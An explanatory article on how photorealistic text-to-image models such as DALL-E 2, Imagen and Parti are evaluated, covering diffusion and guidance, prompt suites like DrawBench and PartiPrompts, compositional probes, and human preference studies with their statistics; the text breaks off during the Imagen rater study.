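# How photorealistic text-to-image models are evaluated: human preference studies, prompt suites and automatic scores

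## Text-to-image models and what there is to measure

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of images paired with text, mostly from the internet. A trained model can combine things that nobody has photographed together, such as a corgi and a house made of sushi. In 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and Google presented Imagen, and both companies claimed that their models' pictures looked real and matched the prompts.

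A claim like that is awkward to test because a prompt has no single correct picture. Looking real and matching the prompt are also different qualities, and because of how the models work, a developer can adjust a finished model to favour one at the expense of the other.

### From noise to picture

DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a real image with its caption and adds random noise to the image, sometimes only a trace and sometimes so much that the image is unrecognisable. A neural network receives the noisy image, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise that was added. The program compares this estimate with the true noise and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The main networks of Imagen and its predecessor GLIDE each went through 2.5 million rounds of 2,048 images, or about five billion noise estimates.

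Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, this time with the user's prompt in place of a caption, and the program removes part of it. The slightly less noisy result goes back into the network for the next step. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, used 150 steps for the samples they displayed and 250 for their evaluations, and one image took about 15 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. Because every run starts from fresh noise, the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

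GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen all start by generating a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Further diffusion models then enlarge it, to 256 by 256 pixels in GLIDE and 1024 by 1024 in the other two. Realism depends partly on these enlarging stages, because they have to supply much of the fine detail. DALL-E 2's developers suspected that the small starting size was why crowded scenes such as Times Square lacked detail.

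### The guidance weight

A diffusion model that simply follows its own noise estimates tends to follow the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in 2021. During training the program deletes the caption from a share of the examples, 10% of them in Imagen's case, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a text. During generation the network makes both estimates at every step, and the program combines them. Saharia, Chan and colleagues, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the Imagen paper, give the rule as

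$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c) = w\,\epsilon(z_t, c) + (1 - w)\,\epsilon(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon(z_t, c)$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the estimate without it, and $w$ is the guidance weight. At $w = 1$ the second term vanishes, leaving only the prompted estimate. Above 1 the second term's coefficient is negative, and the rule exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose that for one pixel the network estimates 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At $w = 5$ the combined value is 5 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7, so guidance increases the prompt's effect on the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5.

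A higher weight makes the image match its prompt better, but Saharia and colleagues found that large weights gave "highly saturated and unnatural images". They traced the fault to a mismatch between training and use. Pixel values in the training images run from −1 to 1, but strong guidance pushes the predicted image outside that range, and the error compounds because the model works on its own output at every step. Their fix, dynamic thresholding, finds a limit at each step that nearly all the pixel values stay within. If that limit is greater than 1, the program clips the few values beyond it and scales the whole image back into range. With this correction, Imagen could use larger weights than earlier models.

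Guidance also reduces variety. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) gave GLIDE and DALL-E 2 the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table" and raised the guidance weight while holding the starting noise fixed. GLIDE's pictures became more alike in camera angle, colour and size. DALL-E 2's stayed varied because an earlier stage of that system had already determined the content of each scene, and the experimenters varied the guidance only in the later stage.

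The tester chooses the weight after training and may choose differently for different tests, which makes evaluation results harder to interpret. Nichol and colleagues used a weight of 1.5 for their main automatic score, because it gave the best result, and 3.0 for images shown to human raters. Both results are reported for GLIDE, but they describe the model at different settings. In most of their internal comparisons, Saharia and colleagues instead plotted results across a range of weights, which is more informative than a single figure but harder to summarize.

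### The systems in order

OpenAI's first DALL-E, from early 2021, built images from tokens instead of using diffusion. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 small visual patterns. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter network to continue a caption with image tokens, one at a time, much as a language model continues a sentence. The compression lost some detail, such as the texture of fur or the writing on a shopfront. They also generated 512 candidates for each caption and used another model to select the best, so the pictures in the paper reflect both DALL-E and the selection process.

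OpenAI followed with GLIDE in December 2021, which applied diffusion with guidance to free-form text and had 3.5 billion parameters, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion. DALL-E 2 (called unCLIP in its paper) came out in April 2022 and Imagen in May. In June, Google showed that the token-by-token method was still competitive. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Parti, which predicts image tokens as DALL-E did but with a better tokenizer and up to 20 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion, also from 2022, is based on the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which requires considerably less computation because it runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels.

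By late 2026, text-to-image models had gone through several generations. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its image tools were producing 4 billion pictures a week. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 joined the main public voting board for image models later that month, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly survey of the rankings.

DALL-E 2 and Imagen process the prompt differently, which matters for much of the evidence about them. DALL-E 2 uses CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model made of two networks, one for images and one for captions. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the two embeddings similar when an image and a caption belong together and dissimilar when they do not. DALL-E 2 first uses the prompt to generate a CLIP image embedding, a kind of numerical summary of a picture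 that would fit the prompt. A diffusion model then generates an image to match that embedding. Many different images fit one embedding, which accounts for much of the variety in the system's output.

The drawback is that the painting stage has to fill in whatever the summary leaves out. Ramesh and colleagues prompted both models with "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and found that DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at giving each cube its proper colour. They suspected that a CLIP embedding records which objects and colours are present but doesn't firmly record which colour belongs to which object. They found some direct evidence for this when they encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had DALL-E 2 recreate them from the embeddings, because the colours of two objects sometimes swapped. The painting stage could also receive the caption itself, but this helped little.

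Imagen passes the prompt through T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone, and its diffusion model uses the resulting sequence of embeddings as it removes the noise, with no such intermediate summary. The language model is frozen, meaning that image training doesn't change it. Saharia and colleagues reasoned that text alone is far more plentiful than text paired with images, so a model that learned from it should handle complicated sentences better. Whether an evaluation shows this benefit depends heavily on whether its prompts include such sentences.

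### Fidelity, alignment and diversity

The cubes help separate the properties that evaluations try to measure. Fidelity is how real or well made an image looks, regardless of the prompt. For an image meant to look like a photograph, this means photorealism, while for an oil painting it is closer to craftsmanship. Alignment is how well the image matches its prompt. (Elsewhere in AI, the word refers to a system's goals and values.) A crisp, well-lit picture of a blue cube on top of a red one has high fidelity but poor alignment, while a blurry picture with the red cube correctly on top has low fidelity but good alignment.

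Diversity is how much a model's images differ when the prompt stays the same, so a rater who sees only one image per prompt cannot judge it. A model that produced the same flawless picture every time it was given the cube prompt would have perfect fidelity and alignment but no diversity.

Diversity matters partly because a narrow range of outputs limits who and what appears in the pictures. Saharia and colleagues warned that a model may drop whole regions of the variety in its training data, and that this could make existing social biases worse. Nichol and colleagues found a related problem in a small public version of GLIDE, which drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". They also found that guidance amplified the model's biases. Guidance can therefore improve alignment while causing harm that neither a fidelity test nor an alignment test would detect.

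### Why there is no answer key

In many areas of machine learning, testers can check a model's output against a known right answer, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. The vase prompt above has no single right answer. It specifies the colour of the vase and of the roses but leaves open the shape of the vase, the number of flowers, the kind of table, the light and the viewpoint. If testers compared generated images pixel by pixel with a photograph of a suitable vase, an excellent image showing the vase from the other side of the table would fail. For a prompt like "A horse riding an astronaut", nobody could take such a photograph.

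Some later systems fill these gaps with prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's prompt into a longer description and the image model works from that. A test of such a system measures the rewriter as well as the image model, and a detail the user never asked for may come from the rewriter.

Without an answer key, evaluators in 2022 relied on people's judgement and on comparison with real photographs. The photographs usually came from COCO (Common Objects in Context, 2014), a public set of everyday scenes with human-written captions. Testers give a model the captions as prompts and compare its images with the original photographs. Most of the 2022 models were tested "zero-shot", meaning they had not been trained on COCO.

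That separation is not always complete. DALL-E was trained on part of the public collection from which COCO's images were drawn, so its training data included some of the test photographs, though none of their captions. Its developers checked and found no appreciable effect on their results. Nichol and colleagues removed every test photograph that resembled something in GLIDE's training data, 21% of the set, and GLIDE's score got only slightly worse.

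COCO has a more serious limitation. Yu and colleagues pointed out that captioned datasets contain only photographs and descriptions of them, whereas much of the appeal of text-to-image models lies in prompts for things that do not exist. A model could do very well on COCO's kitchens and street corners and still respond to "a horse riding an astronaut" by drawing the astronaut on the horse.

Developers used two automatic scores with the COCO test. They measured fidelity with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, so lower is better. They measured alignment with the CLIP score, which uses CLIP to rate how similar an image is to its prompt. Saharia and colleagues used both but did not fully trust either, because FID does not always match human perception and CLIP is bad at counting, so they also asked people to judge the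 images.

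## The prompts: photo captions, test suites and critics' examples

An evaluation can find only the faults that its prompts can bring out. The choice of prompts made a large difference when Yu and colleagues compared Parti with an image search. For each prompt, a program picked the best-fitting picture from about four billion training images, and five raters compared it with Parti's picture. Most of the five found Parti's picture more realistic for 45.2% of COCO captions and 63.2% of the prompts in PartiPrompts, a harder suite by the same team. Most found that Parti's picture matched the prompt better for 55.2% of COCO captions and 75.9% of PartiPrompts.

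The model and the rating procedure were the same in both tests, so the change must come from the prompts. For many PartiPrompts, the search found no suitable photograph. Parti's gain on realism is a little strange, because the search returned real photographs even when they didn't match the prompt. Raters probably marked poor matches down on both questions.

### Why COCO captions stopped separating models

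COCO captions are short, at 10.5 words on average. A typical one is "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil." A model can often get such a picture right from knowing which things usually go together, with little use of grammar. By May 2022, ratings on COCO captions also left almost no room for a better model to score higher. When Saharia and colleagues asked raters whether the captions accurately described the images, real photographs scored 91.9 out of 100 and Imagen's pictures 91.4.

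The choice of prompts mattered for Imagen's own design. Saharia and colleagues trained image models with different text encoders, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. On COCO, the text-only T5-XXL and CLIP's encoder scored about the same on both FID and CLIP score, which gave no reason to prefer either. On DrawBench, the team's new suite, raters preferred the T5-XXL images for alignment with the prompt in all 11 categories. The two tests differed in more than their prompts, however. The COCO test used automatic scores and models with 300 million parameters, while the DrawBench test used human raters and models with 1 billion, because the smaller ones did badly on the harder prompts.

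### DrawBench and PartiPrompts

DrawBench has about 200 prompts in 11 categories.

| Category | What the prompts test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | giving an object the stated colour | "A blue colored dog." |
| Counting | drawing the stated number of things | "Five cars on the street." |
| Conflicting | interactions that clash with expectation | "A panda making latte art." |
| DALL-E | hard prompts from the 2021 DALL-E paper | "A triangular purple flower pot." |
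| Description | long or roundabout descriptions | "A mechanical or electrical device for measuring time." |
| Marcus et al. | prompts from a critique of DALL-E 2 | "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." |
| Misspellings | garbled words | "Tcennis rpacket." |
| Positional | placing one object relative to another | "A stop sign on the right of a refrigerator." |
| Rare Words | unusual vocabulary | "Octothorpe." |
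| Reddit | hard prompts from the DALL-E 2 forum on Reddit | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." |
| Text | writing inside the picture | "A sign that says 'Text to Image'." |

An octothorpe is the # sign. Saharia and colleagues' two examples for Description read like dictionary definitions of a boat and a clock, so a model has to identify the object before it can draw it. Very few of these prompts resemble photo captions.

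Three of the labels identify where a prompt came from, not the skill it tests, so a low score on "Reddit" doesn't show what a model is bad at. The borrowed prompts are also a problem when DALL-E 2 is one of the models compared, as it was when raters preferred Imagen on this suite. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote the prompts in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* to target what they saw as that system's weaknesses, and the Reddit prompts came from a forum where people discussed it. Prompts chosen because one model struggles with them will tend to favor every other model, including ones that are no better overall. A lead over DALL-E 2 in those categories is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead in Counting.

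Yu and colleagues made a related complaint, that DrawBench's labels mix what a prompt is about with what makes it hard. Their own suite, PartiPrompts, has 1,600 English prompts, each with two labels. One is one of 12 categories, including Abstract, Animals, Arts, Illustrations, Outdoor Scenes, People, Produce & Plants, Vehicles and World Knowledge. The other is one of 11 challenge types. "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labeled Animals and Quantity, while "a peaceful lakeside landscape with migrating herd of sauropods" is labeled Outdoor Scenes and Imagination.

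The challenge types also indicate difficulty. About a third of the prompts are Basic ("a rabbit") or Simple Detail, and another third are Fine-grained Detail or Style & Format. The rest fall under seven harder types, including Imagination, Quantity, Perspective, Complex, Writing & Symbols and Linguistic Structures. Some of the linguistic prompts are tricky. In one pair, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the second sentence is either "It waited at the top" or "It waited at the bottom," so the last word determines which animal "it" refers to.

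Yu and colleagues wrote most of the prompts themselves and took about 7% from earlier papers. They allowed only one category and one challenge per prompt, so they set rules for prompts that fit more than one. A prompt with people in it always goes under People, a proper noun usually puts a prompt in World Knowledge, and rarer categories take precedence over common ones. Single labels keep the analysis simple, but some Complex prompts involve several objects, colours and relations at once, and the label doesn't show which of them a model got wrong.

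The labels did prove useful in a comparison of two sizes of Parti. Raters found that the 20-billion-parameter version matched the prompt better than the 3-billion version on 62.7% of the suite. Its advantage was clearest in categories such as Abstract and World Knowledge, and for writing, unusual viewpoints and imaginary scenes. The two were level on Produce & Plants, so a test using only those prompts would have shown no improvement in alignment from the larger model.

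### Probing for particular failures

Test suites are designed for broad coverage, but a critic who suspects a particular weakness can write a few prompts to test for it, as Marcus, Davis and Aaronson did the month DALL-E 2 came out. They tried 14 prompts, with ten images for each at the default settings. They had first run three candidate prompts through Google's image search to see how easily they could find matching pictures, and as a result they dropped two and changed the third.

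DALL-E 2 did some things well. If a prompt named two or three objects, all of them usually appeared. The system followed instructions about viewpoint, and it drew a maple tree in January without leaves. Combining things was much harder. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten pictures had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right. (The first version of this prompt mentioned a "tug-of-war", which OpenAI's filter rejected, apparently because of the last three letters.)

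The success rate for these roughly 140 images depends on how many of a prompt's ten images must be correct. For 5 of the 14 prompts (36%), at least one image was completely correct, but no prompt had all ten correct. Marcus and colleagues thought that the best of ten was a reasonable standard for a graphic artist, who can choose among candidates, but that safety-critical uses required a much higher one.

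This kind of probing finds failures quickly but gives little idea of how common they are. The three authors chose prompts that they expected to be hard, judged the pictures themselves and tested a single system. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested the same suspicion in an experiment with outside judges. The two Harvard psychologists chose 15 relations, based mostly on research into human cognition. Eight were physical, such as *in*, *on* and *under*, and seven involved an agent, such as *pushing*, *kicking* and *helping*. For each relation, they made five prompts by drawing random pairs from six objects and six agents, with a few restrictions, such as allowing only a blanket to cover something.

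Conwell and Ullman tested DALL-E 2 on 75 short prompts describing either physical relations, such as "a teacup under a cylinder", or relations involving an agent, such as one robot helping another. The model produced 18 images for each prompt. Each of the 169 participants viewed ten grids of 18 images and selected every image that matched the prompt above the grid. Average agreement between image and prompt was only 22.2%, with 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for those with an agent. Conwell and Ullman suspected that part of this gap came from viewers interpreting the agent prompts generously, since someone who sees one robot touching another and reads the word "helping" can usually imagine that it is helping.

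*Touching* had the highest agreement, at 42%, but that average covers two very different results. For a child touching a bowl, agreement was 87%. For a monkey touching an iguana it was 11%. Conwell and Ullman argued that a system with a real grasp of touching should manage it whoever touches what, so DALL-E 2's successes probably came from having seen many pictures of children with bowls. That seems likely, though with five prompts per relation one can't rule out that the model was just worse at drawing iguanas. Another of their examples keeps the objects the same: DALL-E 2 easily drew "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". (The second is admittedly an awkward thing to balance.)

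A published method also lets others repeat the test on a later model. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) did so with DALL-E 3, and agreement rose for every relation, from below 40% to above 80% for *in*, *on* and *near*.

### A bet on five prompts

The best-known probe of composition began as an argument on a blog. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, predicted that image models would soon get over DALL-E 2's trouble with combining things. A commenter called Vitor thought this would take something close to general intelligence, and they bet $100 on it. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model, which Alexander could choose, these five prompts (slightly reworded here):

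1. In stained glass, a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child rides through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. As pixel art, a farmer holds a red basketball inside a cathedral.

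The model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. By his count, Imagen had passed three prompts, Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so its images showed robots instead. Readers objected, partly because the robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer.

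Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI then asked ten of the company's raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the llama, because some doubted that the globe near its rear was a bell or that it was attached to the animal. The other three prompts failed. Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the wording. In the sample it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail or a farmer. Hiding the prompt is a useful check because a judge who expects a bell is more likely to see one. Alexander accepted the verdict and left the bet open.

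Surge AI also had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2. They preferred DALL-E 2's for the fox and farmer prompts, although Alexander had scored Imagen three and DALL-E 2 zero. Raters could favor a picture for coming closer to the prompt, which earned no credit under the terms of the bet.

The wait for a winning model was longer than many people expected. The Metaculus forecasting question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had a community forecast of 90% for a win that satisfied Chen, but the question resolved as "No".

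| Pictures from | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen and his team | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Judges still disagreed. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, gave Imagen 3 four out of five based on only four pictures per prompt. GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, settled the bet in June 2025, and Alexander reported the result the following month in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern still had to make a judgement call, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

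Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus described asking GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person and a bear with three heads. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure, on a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven carrying a key. They hardly disagreed about what the model could do, but they explained its failures differently. Alexander compared them to a person trying to hold a long sentence in memory, and expected them to become less common. Marcus thought they reflected a limit inherent in the technology, and predicted that failures this plain would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The five prompts that settled the $100 bet can't show which of them is right.

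By 2026 people were combining earlier test prompts. Willison (2026), a software developer who uses a pelican riding a bicycle as an informal test, posted a reader's picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a pelican rides a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. In 2022 DrawBench had listed a horse riding an astronaut, on its own, as a hard case. The model also added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which the prompt had not mentioned. A judge who only checks for the elements in the prompt would not record the sign. Somebody liked this one picture enough to post it, so it shows that the model can produce such an image, but not how often it does.

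### Choices in building a suite

The size of a suite depends largely on who will judge the pictures. Saharia and colleagues limited DrawBench to about 200 prompts to keep human trials practical. That leaves around 18 prompts per category, so a single prompt can change a category's result by more than 5 percentage points. PartiPrompts has 1,600 prompts, so with five raters per prompt, each question about a pair of models requires 8,000 judgements.

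FineGRAIN, with 760 prompts, falls between the two. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* page, each prompt is tagged with one of 27 failure modes, such as counting, negation or perspective, and a person has labelled each image for whether that failure occurs. There are about 28 prompts per failure mode, and the tags give a much more specific diagnosis than "Complex". However, an image can pass while getting something else in the prompt wrong.

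*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each picture. Each of its 600 prompts has between one and ten test points, drawn from 27 criteria under ten main headings. A model can earn credit for the colour of a hat even if the hand beneath it is wrong. Checking so many points by hand would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to check them. Automatic judging also makes large suites practical, such as the 4,000 prompts in *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

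Templates like Conwell and Ullman's make it easy to change one word and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. They also suit automatic checking, as in GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the pictures. But hardly anyone types "a teacup under a cylinder" into an image generator, and Wang and colleagues complain that the prompts in several earlier suites are mostly short and very repetitive. In their own method, a program picks a theme, a kind of subject and up to five test points at random, and a language model writes a natural sentence around them and notes where each point appears. The resulting prompts are varied and easy to check, but because a language model writes them, they may not match what people ask for. Wang and colleagues also use Gemini both to build the test and to mark it, so any blind spot it has could affect both.

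Liang and colleagues, who work with Tencent's Weixin group, instead based the 16 scenarios in the general half of WeGenBench on real traffic, and gave more prompts to the common ones. Portraits make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts. A score on such a suite is a better guide to what an ordinary user will experience, but a worse guide to rare skills unless the designers deliberately add hard cases, as Liang and colleagues did. The other half of WeGenBench tests only writing inside pictures.

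A longer prompt gives the model more to get wrong, while a very short one depends more on what the model learned in training. Yu and colleagues found that even "the back of a violin" could be quite challenging. They also tested Parti on Localized Narratives, a set of descriptions of COCO photographs that average 42.1 words. Its FID was 15.97 on these, much worse than the 7.23 it got on ordinary captions. Some of that gap may arise because the longer set had fewer photographs to compare against, only 5,000. UniGenBench++ has a short and a long version of every prompt, which allows a fairer comparison, although the long versions also add details of colour, shape and material. Prompt rewriting further blurs the distinction between short and long prompts, because the image model never receives the short prompt.

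Most suites are in English only, but UniGenBench++ and WeGenBench add Chinese. Wang and colleagues' UniGenBench++ has each prompt in both languages, so if a model does worse in Chinese, the language is the likely reason. Liang and colleagues sampled WeGenBench's Chinese and English prompts separately, because users write differently in each language. The Chinese prompts more often involve complicated interactions, for example, and the English ones more often specify what to leave out. Liang and colleagues call this a "natural controlled setup", but that seems to overstate the control, because a gap between the two scores could come from the language or from the different things people ask for. Their design is better for predicting how satisfied each group of users will be, whereas paired prompts make it easier to find out why a model does worse in one language.

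The prompts described so far test capability. DrawBench has no category for social bias, although Saharia and colleagues' preliminary checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Yu and colleagues assigned every prompt involving a person to the People category, partly so that later researchers could use those prompts separately to study fairness. HEIM (Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models), a 2023 benchmark led by Stanford researchers, includes bias and toxicity among its 12 aspects, along with alignment and image quality. Testing for bias requires less specific prompts than testing for alignment, which works best when the prompt specifies every detail. To learn whether a model associates teaching with women, for example, a tester has to leave the teacher's gender unspecified and look at many images.

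### Ambiguous prompts

Raters can have trouble both with prompts that have two readings and with prompts that leave details unspecified. "A portrait of a teacher", for example, has one reading but doesn't specify what the teacher looks like. *A Friendly Face* (2023) notes that OpenAI extended DALL-E 2 to vary the people it drew for prompts like this. Any one of those pictures would satisfy the prompt, and the effect of OpenAI's change is visible only across a set of images.

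The cat prompt in the bet is ambiguous because "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that either the cat or the man is wearing the hat. Surge AI's raters disagreed widely when they compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on this prompt, but their disagreement reflected the ambiguous wording more than the quality of either model. One rater explained that the better model depended on who was supposed to have the hat.

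Another ambiguous prompt went directly from a critique into DrawBench. Marcus and colleagues had asked DALL-E 2 for someone "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter", meaning the coin. None of the pizzas was as small as a coin, but they conceded that some might be a quarter of the usual size. PartiPrompts lists "an owl family" under Quantity, although the prompt doesn't specify a number of owls. It also includes "One morning I chased an elephant in my pajamas", which is deliberately ambiguous, but a rater still needs to know which reading counts as correct. The notes that accompany each test point in UniGenBench++ help because they specify the intended meaning before anyone sees an image.

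### Public prompts in the training data

Once a prompt is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Marcus raised this objection to Alexander's victory. The five prompts had been online for three years, and he argued that a company could easily produce extra training data to cover any known failure. Public prompts do spread quickly, and Marcus's own prompt for a pear in seven pieces appeared in April 2022 and was in DrawBench by May.

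No one knows how much this has inflated any score. Marcus offered an argument and some examples but did not measure leakage. GPT-4o passed the old prompts and failed his new one about the stage, which fits his theory, but the new prompt was also much harder, with five characters and several unnatural body parts. GPT-4o succeeded on a prompt closer in difficulty to the originals, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. This suggests that its skill extends beyond the published wording, at least for scenes of that size. Image models also learn from pictures paired with text, so a leaked prompt would help most if it came with a correct picture, and for years most of the pictures attached to these five prompts were wrong.

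A better test would compare the old prompts with new ones of the same structure and difficulty, such as a heron with a spoon in its beak in place of the raven with its key. If a model did clearly worse on the new set, that would suggest leakage. Templates make such replacements easy to write, which is a good reason to use them despite their stiff wording. Keeping the prompts secret also works, but then outsiders cannot check whether they are ambiguous or favour one company's model.

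## How raters compared DALL-E 2 and Imagen with their rivals

In 2022, OpenAI and Google both had people judge their new models, but they asked different questions and compared the models with different rivals. OpenAI's raters compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, the company's previous model. Google's raters compared Imagen's images for COCO captions with real photographs, and its images for DrawBench prompts with those from DALL-E 2 and three other systems. In each study, the developer of the new model also chose the prompts, wrote the questions and analysed the answers.

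### DALL-E 2 against GLIDE

Ramesh and colleagues ran three tests. For photorealism, a rater saw one picture from each model and chose the more photorealistic one. For caption match, the rater also saw the caption and chose the picture that matched it better. In the diversity test, which was new, the rater saw a 4 by 4 grid of pictures from each model, all made for the same caption, and chose the more diverse grid. The grids used 1,000 captions from COCO. In all three tests, raters could answer "Not sure".

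The first two tests followed the method that Nichol and colleagues had used for GLIDE, which counts a tie ("Not sure") as half a win for each model. This pulls results towards 50%. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 favour GLIDE, 20 favour DALL-E 2 and 50 are "Not sure". DALL-E 2 gets 20 + 25 = 45%, the same as if raters had always made a choice and had split 55 to 45. Ramesh and colleagues did not report how many answers were "Not sure", so a figure of 45% could come from either pattern.

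DALL-E 2's first stage, which turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, is called the prior. The team tested two versions, one that uses diffusion and an autoregressive one that predicts the embedding piece by piece. These are the shares of comparisons that DALL-E 2 won against GLIDE:

| Question | Diffusion prior | Autoregressive prior |
|---|---|---|
| Which looks more photorealistic? | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 47.1% ± 3.1 |
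| Which matches the caption better? | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 41.1% ± 3.0 |
| Which grid is more diverse? | 70.5% ± 2.8 | 62.6% ± 3.0 |

Raters found DALL-E 2's images no more realistic than GLIDE's and somewhat worse at matching the caption, but more varied.

Both models have settings, such as the guidance weight, that affect these results. Trying every combination on people would have been expensive, so Ramesh and colleagues built an automatic stand-in for the raters. They took 15,000 comparisons from their earlier human studies, computed the CLIP embedding of each picture, and fitted a function $f$ that gives every picture a score. The scores are chosen so that the probability of a person preferring picture $y$ to picture $x$ is roughly

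$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{f(x) - f(y)}}$$

Two pictures with equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for $y$ gives about 73%. For each model, the team searched for the settings that did best on this proxy for photorealism, then used those settings in all three tests.

GLIDE got the same tuning as DALL-E 2, which makes the photorealism test fair. The diversity test is less clearly fair, because guidance makes GLIDE's pictures more alike, and tuning for realism may have pushed GLIDE towards strong guidance. To check this, Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE at several guidance weights. At a weight of 2.0, GLIDE was very close to DALL-E 2 on photorealism and caption match, but its pictures were still less diverse, which mostly answers the objection. A smaller worry is that the diversity question doesn't cover whether the pictures fit the caption, so a model could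 in principle win with 16 irrelevant pictures.

OpenAI's publicity relied on an easier comparison. According to its launch page, *DALL·E 2*, evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 to the original DALL-E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for caption matching. They compared 1,000 images from each model, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s DALL·E 2 can churn out hi-res conceptual art from text commands*. These figures are much higher than the 48.9% and 45.3% from the direct comparison with GLIDE, mainly because the original DALL-E was a weaker rival. In one of Nichol and colleagues' tests, raters had already preferred GLIDE to the original DALL-E 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for caption matching. The test conditions may have differed, but DALL-E 2 and GLIDE beat the same model by nearly the same margins, so they are probably close to each other, as the direct comparison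 also found.

### What a margin of 3.1 points means

The ± figures in the table are 95% confidence intervals. For a share $\hat{p}$ out of $n$ independent judgements, the usual approximation is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Ramesh and colleagues give $n$ as 1,000. For photorealism, the standard error is the square root of 0.489 × 0.511 / 1,000, or 0.0158, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from 45.8% to 52.0%, so the result is compatible with a tie but also with a modest loss. The interval for caption match runs from 42.3% to 48.3%, which is a loss, while the interval for diversity starts at 67.7%, which is a clear win.

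The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the raters were an unusual group, or read the question in an unexpected way, the result would shift but the interval would not widen. Ramesh and colleagues call their raters "users" and do not describe how they found or screened them.

### Imagen against photographs

For the COCO study, Saharia and colleagues picked 200 image-caption pairs at random. To test photorealism, they showed raters the original photograph and Imagen's picture for the same caption, and asked "Which image is more photorealistic (looks more real)?" If nobody could tell the two apart, Imagen would get 50%. To test alignment, they showed raters one picture with its caption and asked whether the caption accurately described it. "Yes" scored 100, "somewhat" 50 and "no" 0. Raters scored the original photographs the same way, as a baseline for Imagen's alignment score.

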